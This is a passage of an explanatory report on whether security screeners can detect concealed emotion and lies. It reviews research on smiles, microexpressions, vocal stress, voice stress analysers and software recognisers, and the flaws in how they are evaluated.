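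That estimate now looks much too low. Gosselin and colleagues later put the figure at 60% of adults, according to *Analysis of eye movements in the judgment of enjoyment and non-enjoyment smiles*. Sarah Gunnery and two co-authors found in 2012 that people can produce the smile deliberately. Their test may have underestimated the ability, according to a British Psychological Society article, because nobody told the participants to raise their cheeks and nothing depended on whether they did.

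In *Can Duchenne smiles be feigned?*, Krumhuber and Manstead (2009) compared people who smiled at amusing material with people who smiled on instruction. Duchenne smiles were about equally common in both groups, probably because a broad smile pushes up the cheeks whether or not the person is amused. But other participants who saw a selection of the smiles generally rated the spontaneous and posed ones differently. Posed smiles may therefore differ in ways that a list of the muscles used does not capture, such as how smoothly they develop.

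Müri claims that nobody can produce a genuine expression at will. This may be true of the nerve pathway but still be of little use to an officer, because a traveller only needs a posed smile that the officer takes for genuine. *Focusing on Mouth Movement to Improve Genuine Smile Recognition* reports that viewers correctly distinguish genuine smiles from posed ones about 55% of the time in some studies and closer to 70% in others, compared with 50% for guessing.

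### A positive result for brief expressions

Matsumoto and Hwang thought that earlier studies had found so few microexpressions because they set the maximum duration too low. Unconcealed expressions last about half a second to four seconds, so they argued that anything shorter than half a second should count as a microexpression until someone shows otherwise.

Their experiment also resembles airport screening more closely than the other studies do. They recruited 77 people from the community (41 European Americans and 36 Chinese immigrants) and randomly assigned them either to steal a $100 cheque or to look at it and leave it. At a mock checkpoint on the way to the cheque, a uniformed interviewer asked each participant seven questions in about two minutes. Participants earned extra money and could leave early if every interviewer believed them; otherwise they lost the bonus and had to stay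 for another hour. Two coders who did not know who was lying recorded every emotional expression and how long it lasted. The main analysis covered the three questions that required a lie from those assigned to steal.

The results depended heavily on how long an expression could last and still count as a microexpression. At the traditional limit of 0.2 seconds, one of 40 liars and none of 36 truth-tellers showed a negative expression, so traditional microexpressions were again rare. At 0.3 seconds, four liars and no truth-tellers did, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. At 0.4 seconds, the count was 12 liars and no truth-tellers, and at 0.5 seconds it was 19 liars and three truth-tellers. Expressions that lasted longer than a second did not reliably distinguish the groups.

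The 0.5-second result gives a likelihood ratio of almost 6, higher than for scowling in the photographs of actors. Random assignment also rules out the possibility that the liars were a different sort of person, which is the main weakness of the research on televised pleas. If the result holds up, brief negative expressions help indicate whether someone at a checkpoint is lying.

There are good reasons to wait for a replication. Matsumoto and Hwang tried several time limits on the same small group, without registering in advance which one they expected to work. They combined all the negative emotions because each was too rare to analyse separately, and they warn that this could exaggerate the difference. Although the score was none out of 36, the true rate among honest people could plausibly be as high as 8%, in which case the ratio at 0.4 seconds would be below 4. Both authors are affiliated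 with Humintell, a company that sells training in reading faces. The "malicious intent" in the paper's title was an intention to take a cheque on an experimenter's instructions.

Burgoon had published her critique of microexpressions three months earlier. She was a reviewer of the experiment's paper, but her critique isn't a reply to it. She lists the conditions that must all hold for microexpressions to catch liars. Lying must produce negative emotion, the emotion must reach the face, the person must be unable to control it, and the expression must be a valid sign of lying. The expression must also occur often enough for someone to detect, and detecting it must separate liars from truth-tellers.

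Burgoon finds every link between lying, emotion and expression weak. Liars may feel relief, pleasure at getting away with it, or little emotion if the stakes are low. In an experiment that used the axe scene from *The Shining*, the predicted face appeared on only one of the 14 people who reported pure disgust, none of the 11 who reported surprise, and both of those who reported pure fear. People can also control many expressions deliberately, and honest people show negative ones too. Burgoon thinks that unusual stillness is a more promising cue than any fleeting expression. She overstates her case once, by describing the 697 expressions from 2008 as high-stakes, when they were responses to pictures in a laboratory.

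Burgoon argues that microexpressions, as Ekman and Friesen defined them, are rare, and Matsumoto and Hwang's checkpoint experiment confirmed this. The results also hint that somewhat longer expressions, lasting up to half a second or even a second, may be worth studying. However, expressions of that length overlap with ordinary ones, and nobody has shown that they come from a failed attempt at concealment.

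### What observers notice

Trained coders found most of these leaks by checking video frame by frame. The full coding system takes at least 100 hours to learn, and coding the 78 televised pleas took almost 150,000 judgements. An officer sees a face once, at normal speed, usually while doing something else.

Untrained viewers of the expressions recorded in 2008 could tell deceptive from genuine expressions only slightly better than chance. In the follow-up with more intense pictures, viewers did no better than chance. A screening officer would also need to identify the hidden emotion, since knowing that a calm expression is false doesn't reveal whether it masks fear, grief or irritation.

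People are about as poor at judging lies in general. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled the results of more than 200 documents in 2006 and found that people without special training or equipment were right 54% of the time. They recognised 47% of lies and mistook 39% of true statements for lies, so a judgement that someone is lying is very weak evidence that they are, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2.

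Lies may be hard to spot more because faces give little away than because viewers miss the signs. In 2003 DePaulo and colleagues pooled research on 158 possible cues to deception, including facial, vocal and verbal ones. Most had little or no connection with lying, and the median difference between liars and truth-tellers was about a tenth of a standard deviation. A screener who used a cue of that strength and flagged everyone above the honest average would flag about 54% of liars and 50% of honest people. Many of the lies in that research were trivial, and Matsumoto and Hwang note that none of the studies of facial expressions had measured the expressions in detail at different durations. Better measurement might find better cues, but an officer would still have to notice them.

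Training can apparently help. *Cry Me a River* describes a one-day workshop for psychologists that raised their accuracy on the televised pleas from 46% to 81%. The workshop taught cues the researchers had found in the same collection of videos used for the test, so the result does not show that the skill would carry over to other people telling other lies.

### When leakage is worth looking for

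It is fairly well established that leakage exists. Everyone in the 2008 experiment leaked at some point, and hardly anyone in Hurley and Frank's experiment could keep a brow or mouth completely still. But a leak is useful for screening only if most of the people being sought show it during a short encounter and few others do. The table gives figures for the main candidates.

| Sign | Liars | Truth-tellers | Likelihood ratio |
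|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brow raised in a televised appeal (ten Brinke and colleagues) | 14 of 26 | 4 of 26 | 3.5 |
| Smile without raised cheeks in a televised appeal (ten Brinke and colleagues) | 15 of 26 | 5 of 26 | 3.0 |
| Lower-face microexpression in a televised appeal (*Cry Me a River*) | 4 of 26 | 5 of 26 | 0.8 |
| Negative expression of 0.2 seconds or less at a mock checkpoint (Matsumoto and Hwang) | 1 of 40 | 0 of 36 | too few to say |
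| Negative expression of 0.5 seconds or less at a mock checkpoint (Matsumoto and Hwang) | 19 of 40 | 3 of 36 | 5.7 |
| Negative expression of 1 second or less at a mock checkpoint (Matsumoto and Hwang) | 33 of 40 | 10 of 36 | 3.0 |

The two best-supported ratios, for the brow and the smile, come from people who were trying to look grief-stricken. Few people at an airport are doing that, and ten Brinke and Porter doubt that failed attempts to look distressed would matter when a suspect is simply denying something. The remaining evidence, on brief negative expressions, comes from one experiment. Even in that experiment, a screener using the half-second limit would miss more than half of the liars, and one using the one-second limit would flag more than a quarter of the honest people.

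The people security agencies most want to find may also leak less emotion than these volunteers. ten Brinke and colleagues say people with psychopathic traits are unlikely to leak genuine emotion, and emotionally intelligent people are good at simulating it. Hurley and Frank say their results do not show what someone could do after training and practice with feedback.

Harmless travellers also have feelings to hide. A woman who is afraid of flying may smile at a security officer to avoid making a fuss, and her fear may show through the smile just as an attacker's would.

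## How well can people control emotion in the voice, and do voice stress analysers work?

A traveller who keeps a calm face still has to answer questions, and the voice may be harder to control. Screeners can also listen to it over the telephone. Police forces have spent millions of dollars on software that supposedly detects the stress of lying in a voice.

### How emotion gets into the voice

Speech begins when air from the lungs passes between the vocal folds in the larynx and makes them vibrate. The throat, tongue and lips then shape the sound into words. Emotion can affect the breathing, the vibration and the shaping, as Gruber, Briefer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Emotion in Nonverbal Communication*. A frightened man may breathe fast and speak in short phrases. If the muscles of his larynx tighten, the folds vibrate faster, which raises the fundamental frequency of his voice. If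 he pushes more air through them, his voice gets louder. A smile is also audible because it changes the shape and length of the vocal tract, which shifts its resonances, according to *Even violins can cry*, a study of emotional sounds in speech and music.

The vibration of the vocal folds is also slightly irregular. Jitter is the variation in length from one cycle to the next. Tremor is a slower, rhythmic wavering in pitch and loudness.

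People deliberately adjust pitch, loudness and speed when they ask a question or talk over a noisy crowd, so a nervous traveller should find these the easiest to control. People don't choose the length of each vocal-fold vibration, and tremor is involuntary. Irregularities of this kind could therefore be more useful to a screener, but they have many causes. Tremor can come from cold or fatigue as well as anxiety, and many people in airports are tired. Pitch, loudness and speed are ambiguous too. Gruber and colleagues note that intense joy and panic share acoustic features.

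Liars speak at a slightly higher pitch on average. In the research that DePaulo and colleagues pooled, the difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is twice the median effect for all the cues they examined but still small.

### Can listeners tell real emotion from acted emotion?

Earlier studies had given conflicting answers about how posed and spontaneous emotional speech differ, partly because actors tend to portray strong emotions while recordings of everyday speech mostly contain weak ones. In *The Mirror to Our Soul*, Juslin, Laukka and Bänziger (2017) set out to separate the effect of posing from that of intensity. They collected 1,877 single-sentence clips in five languages from 23 existing datasets. Six people rated how emotional each clip sounded, and the researchers then selected 117 spontaneous and posed clips matched for intensity.

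Thirty-two students rated how genuine the emotion in each clip was, from 0 to 4. The spontaneous clips averaged 3.45 and the posed ones 2.66. The difference remained when Juslin and colleagues matched the clips for intensity, although they had predicted it would disappear. Listeners rated the most intense clips as the most genuine, so overacting does not explain the posed clips' lower scores. The result also held when the researchers left out the clips in Swedish, the listeners' own language, so it did not depend on understanding every word.

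Faked emotion in the voice is therefore somewhat detectable on average. But actors often recite set sentences, so the students may have partly been noticing the sound of reciting. Ratings of posed and genuine clips also overlapped a good deal. A posed clip scored well above the middle of the scale, so listeners generally leaned towards believing it.

Juslin and colleagues compared 428 posed and spontaneous clips on 13 acoustic measures. Specific emotions changed posed and spontaneous voices differently on only five measures when the emotion was weak and three when it was moderate. One of those three was jitter, which was higher in posed anger than in real anger but lower in posed sadness than in real sadness, as one would expect if actors cannot set it deliberately. The collection had too little moderately intense fear to include in the moderate comparison, so the evidence is thinnest for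 fear, the emotion that matters most to screeners.

In a last experiment, 17 people heard the 60 spontaneous clips and chose among eight emotions or "other". On average, 72% picked the most popular answer for intense clips, 58% for moderate ones and 46% for weak ones, compared with 11% expected from random guessing. These figures measure agreement among listeners rather than accuracy, but they suggest that strong emotion is much easier to hear than weak emotion. Strong emotion was also rare, and the researchers had already discarded 781 of the 1,877 clips because they sounded barely emotional or unemotional. A traveller telling an officer his destination would probably sound like the discarded clips.

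Laughter and crying may be harder to fake than speech, though few people laugh or cry at a security checkpoint. In *The neural basis of authenticity recognition in laughter and crying*, Kosilo, Costa and colleagues (2021) found that 32 listeners rated acted laughs and sobs as clearly less authentic than real ones.

### What happens when people try to sound unemotional

Someone with something to hide usually wants to sound calm, which is a different task from acting an emotion. The best evidence on this comes from business schools. On earnings calls, executives of listed companies present the quarter's results and answer analysts' questions, and investors study the executives' voices for signs of trouble. Companies have responded by training executives to control how they sound. *The Hidden Message in What Executives Say*, from Smith School of Business, describes a survey of the officials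 who prepare executives for these calls, conducted by Blake Steenhoven, who teaches accounting at Queen's University in Canada. Nearly half said they had tried to limit the emotion in a manager's voice.

Steenhoven, Kristina Rennekamp and Brian White then tested whether the training works. They had 94 MBA students play chief executives and record mock earnings calls, with and without coaching to keep emotion out of their voices. Almost 1,200 people rated the recordings. According to Smith School of Business' *Tapes Tell All*, the coached speakers lowered their pitch and volume, varied both less, and spoke more slowly. Listeners thought they sounded less emotional, and variation in pitch seemed to influence that impression most.

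The listeners also thought the coached speakers sounded less natural. *Emotion Suppression in Firm Disclosures* summarises a follow-up experiment in which suppressing emotion made speakers seem less competent and less trustworthy. So the students could remove emotion from their voices, but doing so made them somewhat less credible.

An officer who treated a flat, unnatural voice as a sign of concealment would also suspect people who sound unnatural for many other reasons, such as speaking a foreign language or reciting an answer they have prepared for immigration. The experiment showed only that people can flatten their voices on request when reading a script, which is easier than flattening a voice that is shaking with fear. The students were reading about an imaginary company and had no real bad news to hide.

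### Does fear survive the coaching?

In *Fear Cautions, Anger Commands*, Sul, Wang and Zhu (2025) used an algorithm to score emotion in executives' voices on real earnings calls. The algorithm had been trained to detect emotion from vocal cues, and the executives worked for companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. When executives sounded more afraid, their companies tended to do worse afterwards, especially if they were announcing good earnings. Those executives also bought fewer of their own company's shares and invested less. Anger had the opposite association and was linked to later growth.

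Executives on these calls have rehearsed, often with coaches, and have a strong reason to sound confident. If fear in their voices still predicts trouble, then practice does not remove every sign of it, which would be encouraging for anyone who hopes to detect fear in voices at a border. There are two problems with that conclusion.

Sul and colleagues' algorithm may not have measured fear. In *Listen Closely*, Ewertz, Knickrehm and colleagues (2025) tested the kind of software used in earlier studies of executives, most of which was trained on recordings of actors. The models classified acted speech like their training material almost perfectly, but did no better than chance on executives speaking in real calls. Their scores were also largely unrelated to how the companies later performed. An "afraid" label from software trained on actors may therefore be weak evidence of fear. Sul and colleagues'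 scores did predict performance, so their algorithm detected something, but it could have been tiredness or hesitation rather than fear.

Ewertz and colleagues also built a model that adapts to recordings of real calls. It classified executives' tone significantly better than chance, and its scores were associated with companies' later performance. Ruhr University Bochum's *This is what executives inadvertently reveal* (2023) reported a similar result from an earlier stage of the project. Together, these results are fair evidence that executives' voices contain information that is missing from their scripts.

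The other difficulty is that screeners generally can't benefit from a weak signal the way investors can. A fund that bets on hundreds of companies makes money if it is right slightly more often than wrong. An officer has to decide about one traveller without ever having heard that person's normal voice. A model for checkpoints would also need training on recordings from checkpoints, with reliable labels for what the travellers felt. El-Tawil and colleagues' experiment with monologues showed that observers cannot supply those labels just by listening.

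### Software that changes the voice as it speaks

Software can now help people control the emotion in their voices during telephone and video calls. In *Covert digital manipulation of vocal emotion alter speakers' emotional states*, Aucouturier, Johansson and colleagues (2016) secretly changed the emotional tone of people's voices as they talked and played the altered voices back to them. The speakers did not notice the change or try to correct it, and their mood shifted towards the emotion they heard.

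Anyone can now alter the emotional tone of running speech with *DAVID*, a free, open-source program. *Algorithmic voice transformations reveal the phonological basis of language-familiarity effects* used it to make the same French or Japanese recording sound happier, sadder or more afraid. Related tools can simulate a smile, a tremor or a rough voice. In 2016, Lund University suggested that this kind of technology could be used to change the emotional atmosphere of online meetings.

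These researchers built their tools to study emotion, and none of them tried to fool a screener. But if a program can add a smile to a voice without the speaker noticing, a stranger on the other end of the line is unlikely to notice either. The caller might also benefit, since hearing a more cheerful version of their own voice seems to make people feel a little more cheerful. Remote voice screening, unlike face-to-face screening, therefore needs some assurance that the sound has not passed through such a program.

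People edit their voices even without bad intentions. Steenhoven describes a company that recorded a slow-speaking executive's presentation before a call and sped it up by computer. The company sped it up too much, and he sounded like a cartoon chipmunk on the call.

### The microtremor claim

Voice stress analysers are supposed to overcome deliberate control by measuring something that speakers cannot hear or adjust. The idea goes back to a 1971 article by the physiologist Olof Lippold on microtremors, tiny oscillations in muscles during voluntary contraction. Manufacturers reasoned that lying causes stress, that stress changes the microtremors in the muscles of the larynx, and that a computer can detect the change in a recording.

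Damphousse, Pointon and colleagues (2007) describe two of the best-known products in *Assessing the Validity of Voice Stress Analysis Tools in a Jail Setting*, a study funded by the US Department of Justice. The Computer Voice Stress Analyzer (CVSA) draws a chart of each answer. A peak shaped like an upside-down V counts as truthful, and one with a flattened top as deceptive. The examiner mixes the questions that matter with neutral ones, such as the person's name, and questions the person has agreed to answer falsely, such as whether they have ever broken the speed limit. Stress on the questions that matter should stand out by comparison.

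Layered Voice Analysis (LVA) came from Israel. Its makers said it applied 8,000 algorithms to 129 voice frequencies, but they had not released the method for scientific review. They also said it could distinguish the stress of lying from other stress, and its output covered uncertainty, anxiety and sexual arousal. In their marketing, they claimed a success rate of nearly 100% when experts used it, without citing a study.

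The makers infer stress from the voice and then lying from the stress, and each step needs its own test. The evidence for the first step is mixed. US Air Force researchers found that two analysers could recognise stress in speech, but another team compared CVSA's readings with blood pressure and stress hormones and found no relationship. On the second step, the Air Force researchers concluded that the devices could not easily distinguish the stress of deception from anger or fear. Even a perfect stress detector would therefore flag passengers who were only nervous about flying.

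Voice stress analysers did badly in most early tests of lie detection. The Computer Voice Stress Analyzer (CVSA) was right about 52% of the time in an experiment with a staged crime and about 50% of the time in one with a mock theft. In 2003, a Defense Department study tested another analyser, the Vericator, on people playing smugglers at a mock checkpoint. Damphousse and colleagues list that study among those with results no better than chance.

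They found only two studies that suggested voice stress analysers could detect lies, and neither had been peer reviewed. In the more substantial one, from 2005, five programs analysed recordings of 56 interviews from criminal cases and were right about 68% of the time on average, with somewhat better results for experienced users. That accuracy would be useful if it held up, but it is often uncertain who was lying in recordings from police files, because some truthful suspects are convicted and some liars never are.

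The makers of voice stress analysers reasonably answered the bad results by saying that a student in a laboratory has nothing to lose by lying, so there may be no stress to detect. They also complained that many of the critics belonged to the polygraph profession, which had lobbied several states to keep its competitors out. Neither side had a test on people with a real reason to lie, run by researchers who could find out whether they had lied.

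### The Oklahoma jail study

Damphousse and colleagues ran that test in the Oklahoma County jail in February and March 2006. They randomly selected men who had been arrested within the previous two days and asked them whether they had used marijuana in the past 30 days, or cocaine, heroin, methamphetamine or PCP in the past three days. They then requested urine samples to check the men's answers. Of the 356 men selected, 319 completed both the interview and the urine test.

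The interviewers took each maker's week-long training course, and both companies approved the questions in advance. The study used CVSA for the first half and LVA for the second. Months later, the interviewers went through the output and decided which answers it marked as deceptive. Experts from the two companies did the same independently, and none of them, interviewers or experts, knew the urine results.

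Averaged over the five drugs and both products, the software caught 15% of the lies and flagged 8.5% of the truthful answers. CVSA caught 8% of lies and flagged about 10% of truthful answers, so a flag from it was slight evidence that the person was telling the truth. LVA did better, catching 21% of lies and flagging 5% of truthful answers.

The researchers concluded that neither product detected lies better than chance. The National Institute of Justice's *Voice Stress Analysis* (2008), an official summary of the study, compares the programs to flipping a coin. LVA's figures give a likelihood ratio of about 4.5, higher than the ratio for a scowl in the photographs of actors. That seems inconsistent with chance performance, but there are several reasons not to trust the ratio.

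Part of the explanation is that the researchers compared performance with chance by plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate. The diagonal line on this plot represents tests that flag liars and honest people equally often, whether they flag 5% of both groups or 95%. A test that flags hardly anyone always falls close to the line, even if its sensitivity is high relative to its false-alarm rate. Catching 15% of lies and passing 91.5% of truthful answers gives an average success rate of 53%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

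LVA's high average depended on very few people. The average gives each drug equal weight, and the two best results were for opiates, where LVA flagged one of three men counted as deceptive, and PCP, where it flagged two of five. The man it flagged for opiates had said he had used heroin but tested negative. He was hardly trying to hide anything, and may have misremembered the date.

Counting each man once is a fairer test. Damphousse and colleagues did this by comparing whether a man had given any deceptive answer with whether the software had flagged any of his answers. They left out men who admitted using marijuana but tested negative, since many had probably misjudged the 30 days. LVA's ratio fell to about 1.9, which could easily have arisen by chance in a group of that size, and CVSA's was 1. When the companies' own experts read the output, both products did worse than chance.

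| Reading of the output | Deceptive, flagged | Truthful, flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSA, interviewers, average over five drugs | 8.0% | 10.4% | 0.8 |
| LVA, interviewers, average over five drugs | 21.4% | 4.8% | 4.5 |
| CVSA, interviewers, each man counted once | 14 of 40 | 38 of 108 | 1.0 |
| LVA, interviewers, each man counted once | 11 of 40 | 14 of 95 | 1.9 |
| CVSA, company expert, all answers | 7 of 36 | 102 of 379 | 0.7 |
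| LVA, company experts, all answers | 3 of 68 | 45 of 668 | 0.7 |

The experts and the interviewers often disagreed about the same output. The correlation between their readings ranged from 0.11 to 0.52, depending on the product and the drug, while the researchers wanted at least 0.80. When trained people disagree this much about a chart, the result depends heavily on who reads it.

In the study, the interviewers' readings of LVA were correct for 87% of all answers, but this figure is misleading because only about 9% of the answers were deceptive. A machine that called every answer truthful would have been correct about 91% of the time.

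### Objections from the makers, and a second test

After the interviews, the American distributor of LVA objected to how the researchers had used it. The company said that the questions came too fast, that answering in full sentences was unnatural, and that the men faced no real consequences for lying. It recommended repeating the study in a quieter place with a different format.

The objection about full sentences is weak, because the researchers had wanted yes-or-no answers and the company's trainers had insisted on full sentences. Before the LVA interviews began, the researchers had also sent their plan to a company trainer, who replied that they had set it up better than anyone and added, "It should work!" Damphousse and colleagues took the letter seriously enough to recommend further tests, but remarked that its conditions would make LVA almost impossible to test with a study like theirs.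 They learned afterwards that the company had a separate product for yes-or-no answers, called Gate Keeper, which it intended for airports. The jail study does not show how Gate Keeper would have performed.

The objection about the consequences of lying is stronger. The interviews were confidential, and the men knew that a urine test would follow. A suspect in a murder inquiry has much more to fear. Damphousse and colleagues concede this, but 46% of the men who tested positive for cocaine denied using it, so many evidently thought the truth worth hiding. Higher stakes would not necessarily help the software either, because honest people are also more afraid when a mistake could send them to prison.

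Harry Hollien and colleagues later addressed some of the objections with a double-blind test of LVA, in which the examiners could not know who was lying. The examiners caught 42% to 56% of lies, depending on the conditions, with false-alarm rates of 40% to 65%. Even the best hit rate combined with the lowest false-alarm rate gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.4.

The devices would also be awkward to use at an airport. Even in a fairly quiet room in the jail, CVSA's microphone had to be right in front of the speaker's mouth but not too close, and distortion made about half of the charts unreadable to the company's expert. Preparing one LVA interview for analysis took about an hour. Nevertheless, the aviation security law that Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001 named voice stress analysis among the technologies that could help keep dangerous people off aircraft.

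### The device as a deterrent

CVSA's maker said in 2006 that more than 1,400 American law enforcement agencies used it. If each spent about $11,500 on equipment and training, the total would have been over $16 million. Police officers may be partly right to think that it works, because people seem to lie less when they believe a machine will catch them.

Psychologists call this the bogus pipeline effect, and the jail study gives a rough measure of it. In 2003, some of the same researchers had asked men in the same jail about drugs without voice software, and 40% of those who tested positive for at least one drug denied using any. When the software was used, only 14% did (30 of 215). The researchers had not said that the software detected lies, but many of the men called it a lie detector.

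The software may not explain all of the fall in denials, because the two surveys differed in other ways. The earlier one took place more than two years before, in a hallway, and was about four times as long. The effect was weakest for cocaine, one of the drugs that men most wanted to hide. Among those who tested positive for it, denials fell only from 52% to 46%, compared with a fall from 33% to 11% for marijuana. Many men apparently admitted the lesser offence but not the more serious one. This is discouraging for a security agency, since the people it is looking for have far more to hide than marijuana use.

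The deterrent effect depends on people believing that the software can detect lies, whether or not it can, so a fake device might work as well. The National Institute of Justice points out that the effect may fade as people learn how the tests turned out. By the time of the jail study, websites were already selling manuals on beating voice analysers for $35 to $80. Belief in the software is also dangerous for innocent people. Damphousse and colleagues mention several cases in which suspects apparently confessed to crimes they had not committed after hearing that the software had caught them lying. Some decided that they must have committed the crime and forgotten it.

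## Can software detect emotion behind a controlled face?

Software can examine every frame of a recording, which an officer watching a queue cannot do. A camera running at 200 frames a second takes 40 pictures of an expression that lasts a fifth of a second, and a program can measure the brow and mouth in each one. It can also measure timing, such as how quickly a smile develops, which people judge poorly by eye. If concealment leaves traces too quick or faint for people to notice, software is the obvious way to look for them.

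### Real and faked pain

The best-known evidence that software can detect emotion behind a controlled face comes from a 2014 study of pain by Marian Bartlett and three colleagues. They used video clips of people with a hand in ice water and of people pretending to be in pain. According to University at Buffalo's *OUCH! Computer system spots fake expressions of pain better than people* (2014), 205 observers took part across two experiments. Untrained observers did no better than chance at telling real pain from faked, and training raised accuracy to only 55%. The Computer Expression Recognition Toolbox (CERT), which measures facial movements automatically, was right 85% of the time.

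According to UC San Diego's *computers spot false faces better than people*, the way faces moved, rather than any single muscle, distinguished the fakers. The most useful clue was that their mouths opened and closed too regularly. This fits the earlier evidence that posed smiles use the same muscles as spontaneous ones but may develop differently.

If the program made both kinds of error equally often, its likelihood ratio was about 5.7 (85% divided by 15%), which would be impressive for any sign of deception. But the people in this study were faking an expression, while a smuggler is usually trying to hide one. Overly regular mouth movements may reveal faked pain without helping to detect emotion in someone who keeps a blank face. The researchers said they did not yet know whether faked expressions in general are too regular.

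Few researchers have followed up on the result. *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment*, a 2026 review, mentions only "a few studies" of real and faked pain. Besides the 85% result, it describes a similar experiment with 26 people in which software scored 88% and human observers 49%. It cites the same source for both, so the second result may not independently confirm the first.

Software has had more trouble with pain outside the laboratory. For *Classification of elderly pain severity from automated video clip facial action unit*, researchers at a Thai hospital used a smartphone to film 255 patients with chronic pain. The best program sorted them into mild, moderate and severe pain with 58% accuracy. Nobody was faking, so this was a different task, but the drop in accuracy is typical. According to *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, a 2023 review, programs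 that code facial movements work very well when researchers control the images and much less well on freer expressions.

### How engineers build a microexpression recogniser

Engineers have also tried to build programs that recognise microexpressions. These programs need examples to learn from, and microexpressions are rare even when people are lying. Yan, Li and colleagues (2014) describe in *CASME II* how they collected one of the most widely used sets of examples. They sat 35 young adults under steady lamps and showed them film clips, including a horror film, a tooth extraction and an advertisement for 7 Up. About half had to keep a neutral face throughout. The others had to suppress an expression only when they noticed themselves making one.

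The volunteers made nearly 3,000 facial movements. Two coders discarded irrelevant ones, such as pressing the lips together to swallow, and any that were too faint to time. Of the rest, they generally kept those that lasted half a second or less. That left 247 microexpressions from 26 people, or about 8% of the movements.

The coders labelled each microexpression according to the muscles involved, what the volunteer reported feeling and what was happening in the film. They labelled 60 as disgust, 33 as happiness, 27 as "repression", 25 as surprise and the remaining 102 as "others". There was no separate category for fear. Because the labels depend partly on a rule about muscles, under which a wrinkled nose counts towards disgust, a program can get many of them right by learning that rule, which is easier than learning what the volunteers felt.

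Yan and colleagues built a simple recogniser to show what could be done with the recordings. It lined up the faces and compared the brightness of each pixel with that of its neighbours, both within a frame and from one frame to the next. It then counted the resulting patterns, and a classifier learned which counts went with which label. The program chose the correct label out of five 63% of the time. Answering "others" every time would have been correct 41% of the time.

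Volunteers in such experiments have little reason to try hard, so Zhao, Liu and colleagues paid theirs to keep a straight face (*Differences in brain activations between micro- and macro-expressions based on electroencephalography*, 2022). A supervisor watched each of the 80 volunteers on a monitor during funny and frightening films. Volunteers lost two yuan for every expression the supervisor noticed and gained ten if there were none. Even so, 78 of the 80 made at least one happy and one fearful expression.

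This is good evidence that a camera would often have something to detect, even when people try to hide their emotions. But the researchers chose films that an earlier group had rated at least six out of seven for intensity, and few people in a security queue feel that strongly. They also counted expressions of any length.

### Scores on new recordings

Recognition software has improved a great deal since 2014. *STAG* (2026) reports a program that correctly labelled, on average, 84% of the CASME II recordings in each category when there were five categories and 93% when there were three. Guessing would score 20% and 33%.

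These scores come from a much easier task than screening. The program receives a short clip that already contains a microexpression and only has to label it. It doesn't have to find the expression in several minutes of talking and swallowing, or decide whether the person was lying. The labels are usually positive, negative and surprise, so fear and disgust count as the same answer.

The scores also rest on few examples. *MEDN* (2026) mainly used 145 clips from CASME II in the three-category task. *SAC²-Net* (2026) lists two other common sets, SAMM with 159 clips from 32 people and SMIC with 164 clips from 16 people. A newer set, DFME, is far larger, with 7,526 clips from 656 people.

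A program trained on one set of videos usually does worse on another. *AU-LLM* (2025) describes a program that detects individual muscle movements in microexpressions. Its developers trained it on the CASME II set and tested it on SAMM, then did the reverse. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of real movements that a program finds with the share of its detections that are correct. A program that found half of the movements, and was right in half of its detections, would score 50%. This one scored 49.9% in one direction and 52.8% in the other. An older program had scored 36.5% and 46.1%, so performance is improving, but from a low level.

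*Apex-Centered Spatio-Temporal Rank Pooling and Gradient Attention for Micro-Expression Recognition* (2025) attributes this kind of drop to differences in the people, the recording conditions and how researchers provoked the emotions. CASME II and SAMM are fairly alike in these respects, since both contain volunteers filmed at 200 frames a second under controlled lighting. Airport footage would differ from either dataset far more than the two differ from each other. Researchers have begun to collect microexpressions from ordinary conversation, as in *Trimodal Context-Aware Micro-Expression Recognition in Real-World Conversations* (2026), which should eventually make the tests more realistic.

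### Testing on people the program has already seen

Some published scores are too high because the same people appear in both the training and the test recordings. Suppose a man contributes ten clips, eight of which are labeled "disgust". If researchers shuffle all the clips and set some aside for testing, the program can learn that this man's face usually means disgust. It will then do well on his test clips without having learned anything about his expressions. This does not help at a checkpoint, where every face is new to the program.

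Researchers can avoid the problem by testing the program only on people it wasn't trained on. With 26 volunteers, they train it on 25, test it on the one left out, and repeat this until each person has been left out once. Most work on the smaller microexpression datasets now uses this method, and *AULLM++* (2026) describes keeping the people in the training and test data separate as crucial.

Varanka, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Data Leakage and Evaluation Issues in Micro-Expression Analysis*, looked at studies in which information about the test data had leaked into training. When they fixed the leaks, performance sometimes fell drastically, and some models did about as well as random guessing.

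### Lying job applicants

Clip-by-clip splitting also explains much of the most striking recent claim about lie detection from video. In *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying*, Suen, Hung and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on real job interviews at a Taiwanese company. The 121 applicants recorded answers to five questions on their phones, with no interviewer present. They then filled in a confidential questionnaire about how far they had promoted themselves honestly, defended themselves honestly, invented things or hidden things. The network estimated their four questionnaire scores from facial expressions and head movements.

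Self-reports are a reasonable choice because only the applicants knew how much they had made up, and the researchers promised not to tell the employer. Correlations between the network's estimates and the applicants' own scores ranged from 0.89 to 0.96. On that basis, the researchers say their models explained 84% of the variation in deceptive behaviour and 91% in honest self-presentation.

But the researchers had cut each interview into 11 five-minute clips, each starting a minute after the last, and randomly assigned 80% of the resulting 1,331 clips to training, 10% to validation and 10% to the final test. Neighbouring clips shared four of their five minutes, and a test clip from the middle of an interview had about a 96% chance of having at least one of its two neighbours in the training set. All clips from the same applicant also had the same scores. The network could therefore predict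 the scores very accurately by matching a test clip to training clips of the same applicant.

Suen and colleagues also ran a fairer test on 30 other applicants whose videos had not been used in training. The correlations fell to between 0.53 and 0.72, so the estimates accounted for roughly 28% to 52% of the variation. With only 30 people, the true value behind a correlation of 0.53 could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 0.75.

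The software still did much better than people. Thirty human resources professionals each rated three of the same videos, and their ratings correlated with the applicants' own at between −0.26 and 0.15. The professionals also barely agreed with one another. The comparison somewhat favours the software, because it had learned from the questionnaire answers of 121 similar applicants and the professionals had seen none. Even so, the result on new applicants is worth replicating in a larger study.

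It is less clear that the software detected lying. Each applicant had a single set of scores for the whole interview, so the network could not learn how a person's face differs between a lie and a true answer. It may instead have learned to recognize the sort of person who admits to exaggerating. Suen and colleagues found some evidence of such a link, as applicants whom another program rated as more neurotic and less extraverted reported inventing more. The personality ratings explained about 14% of the variation in reported invention. A border agency that used such a system might mostly select anxious people.

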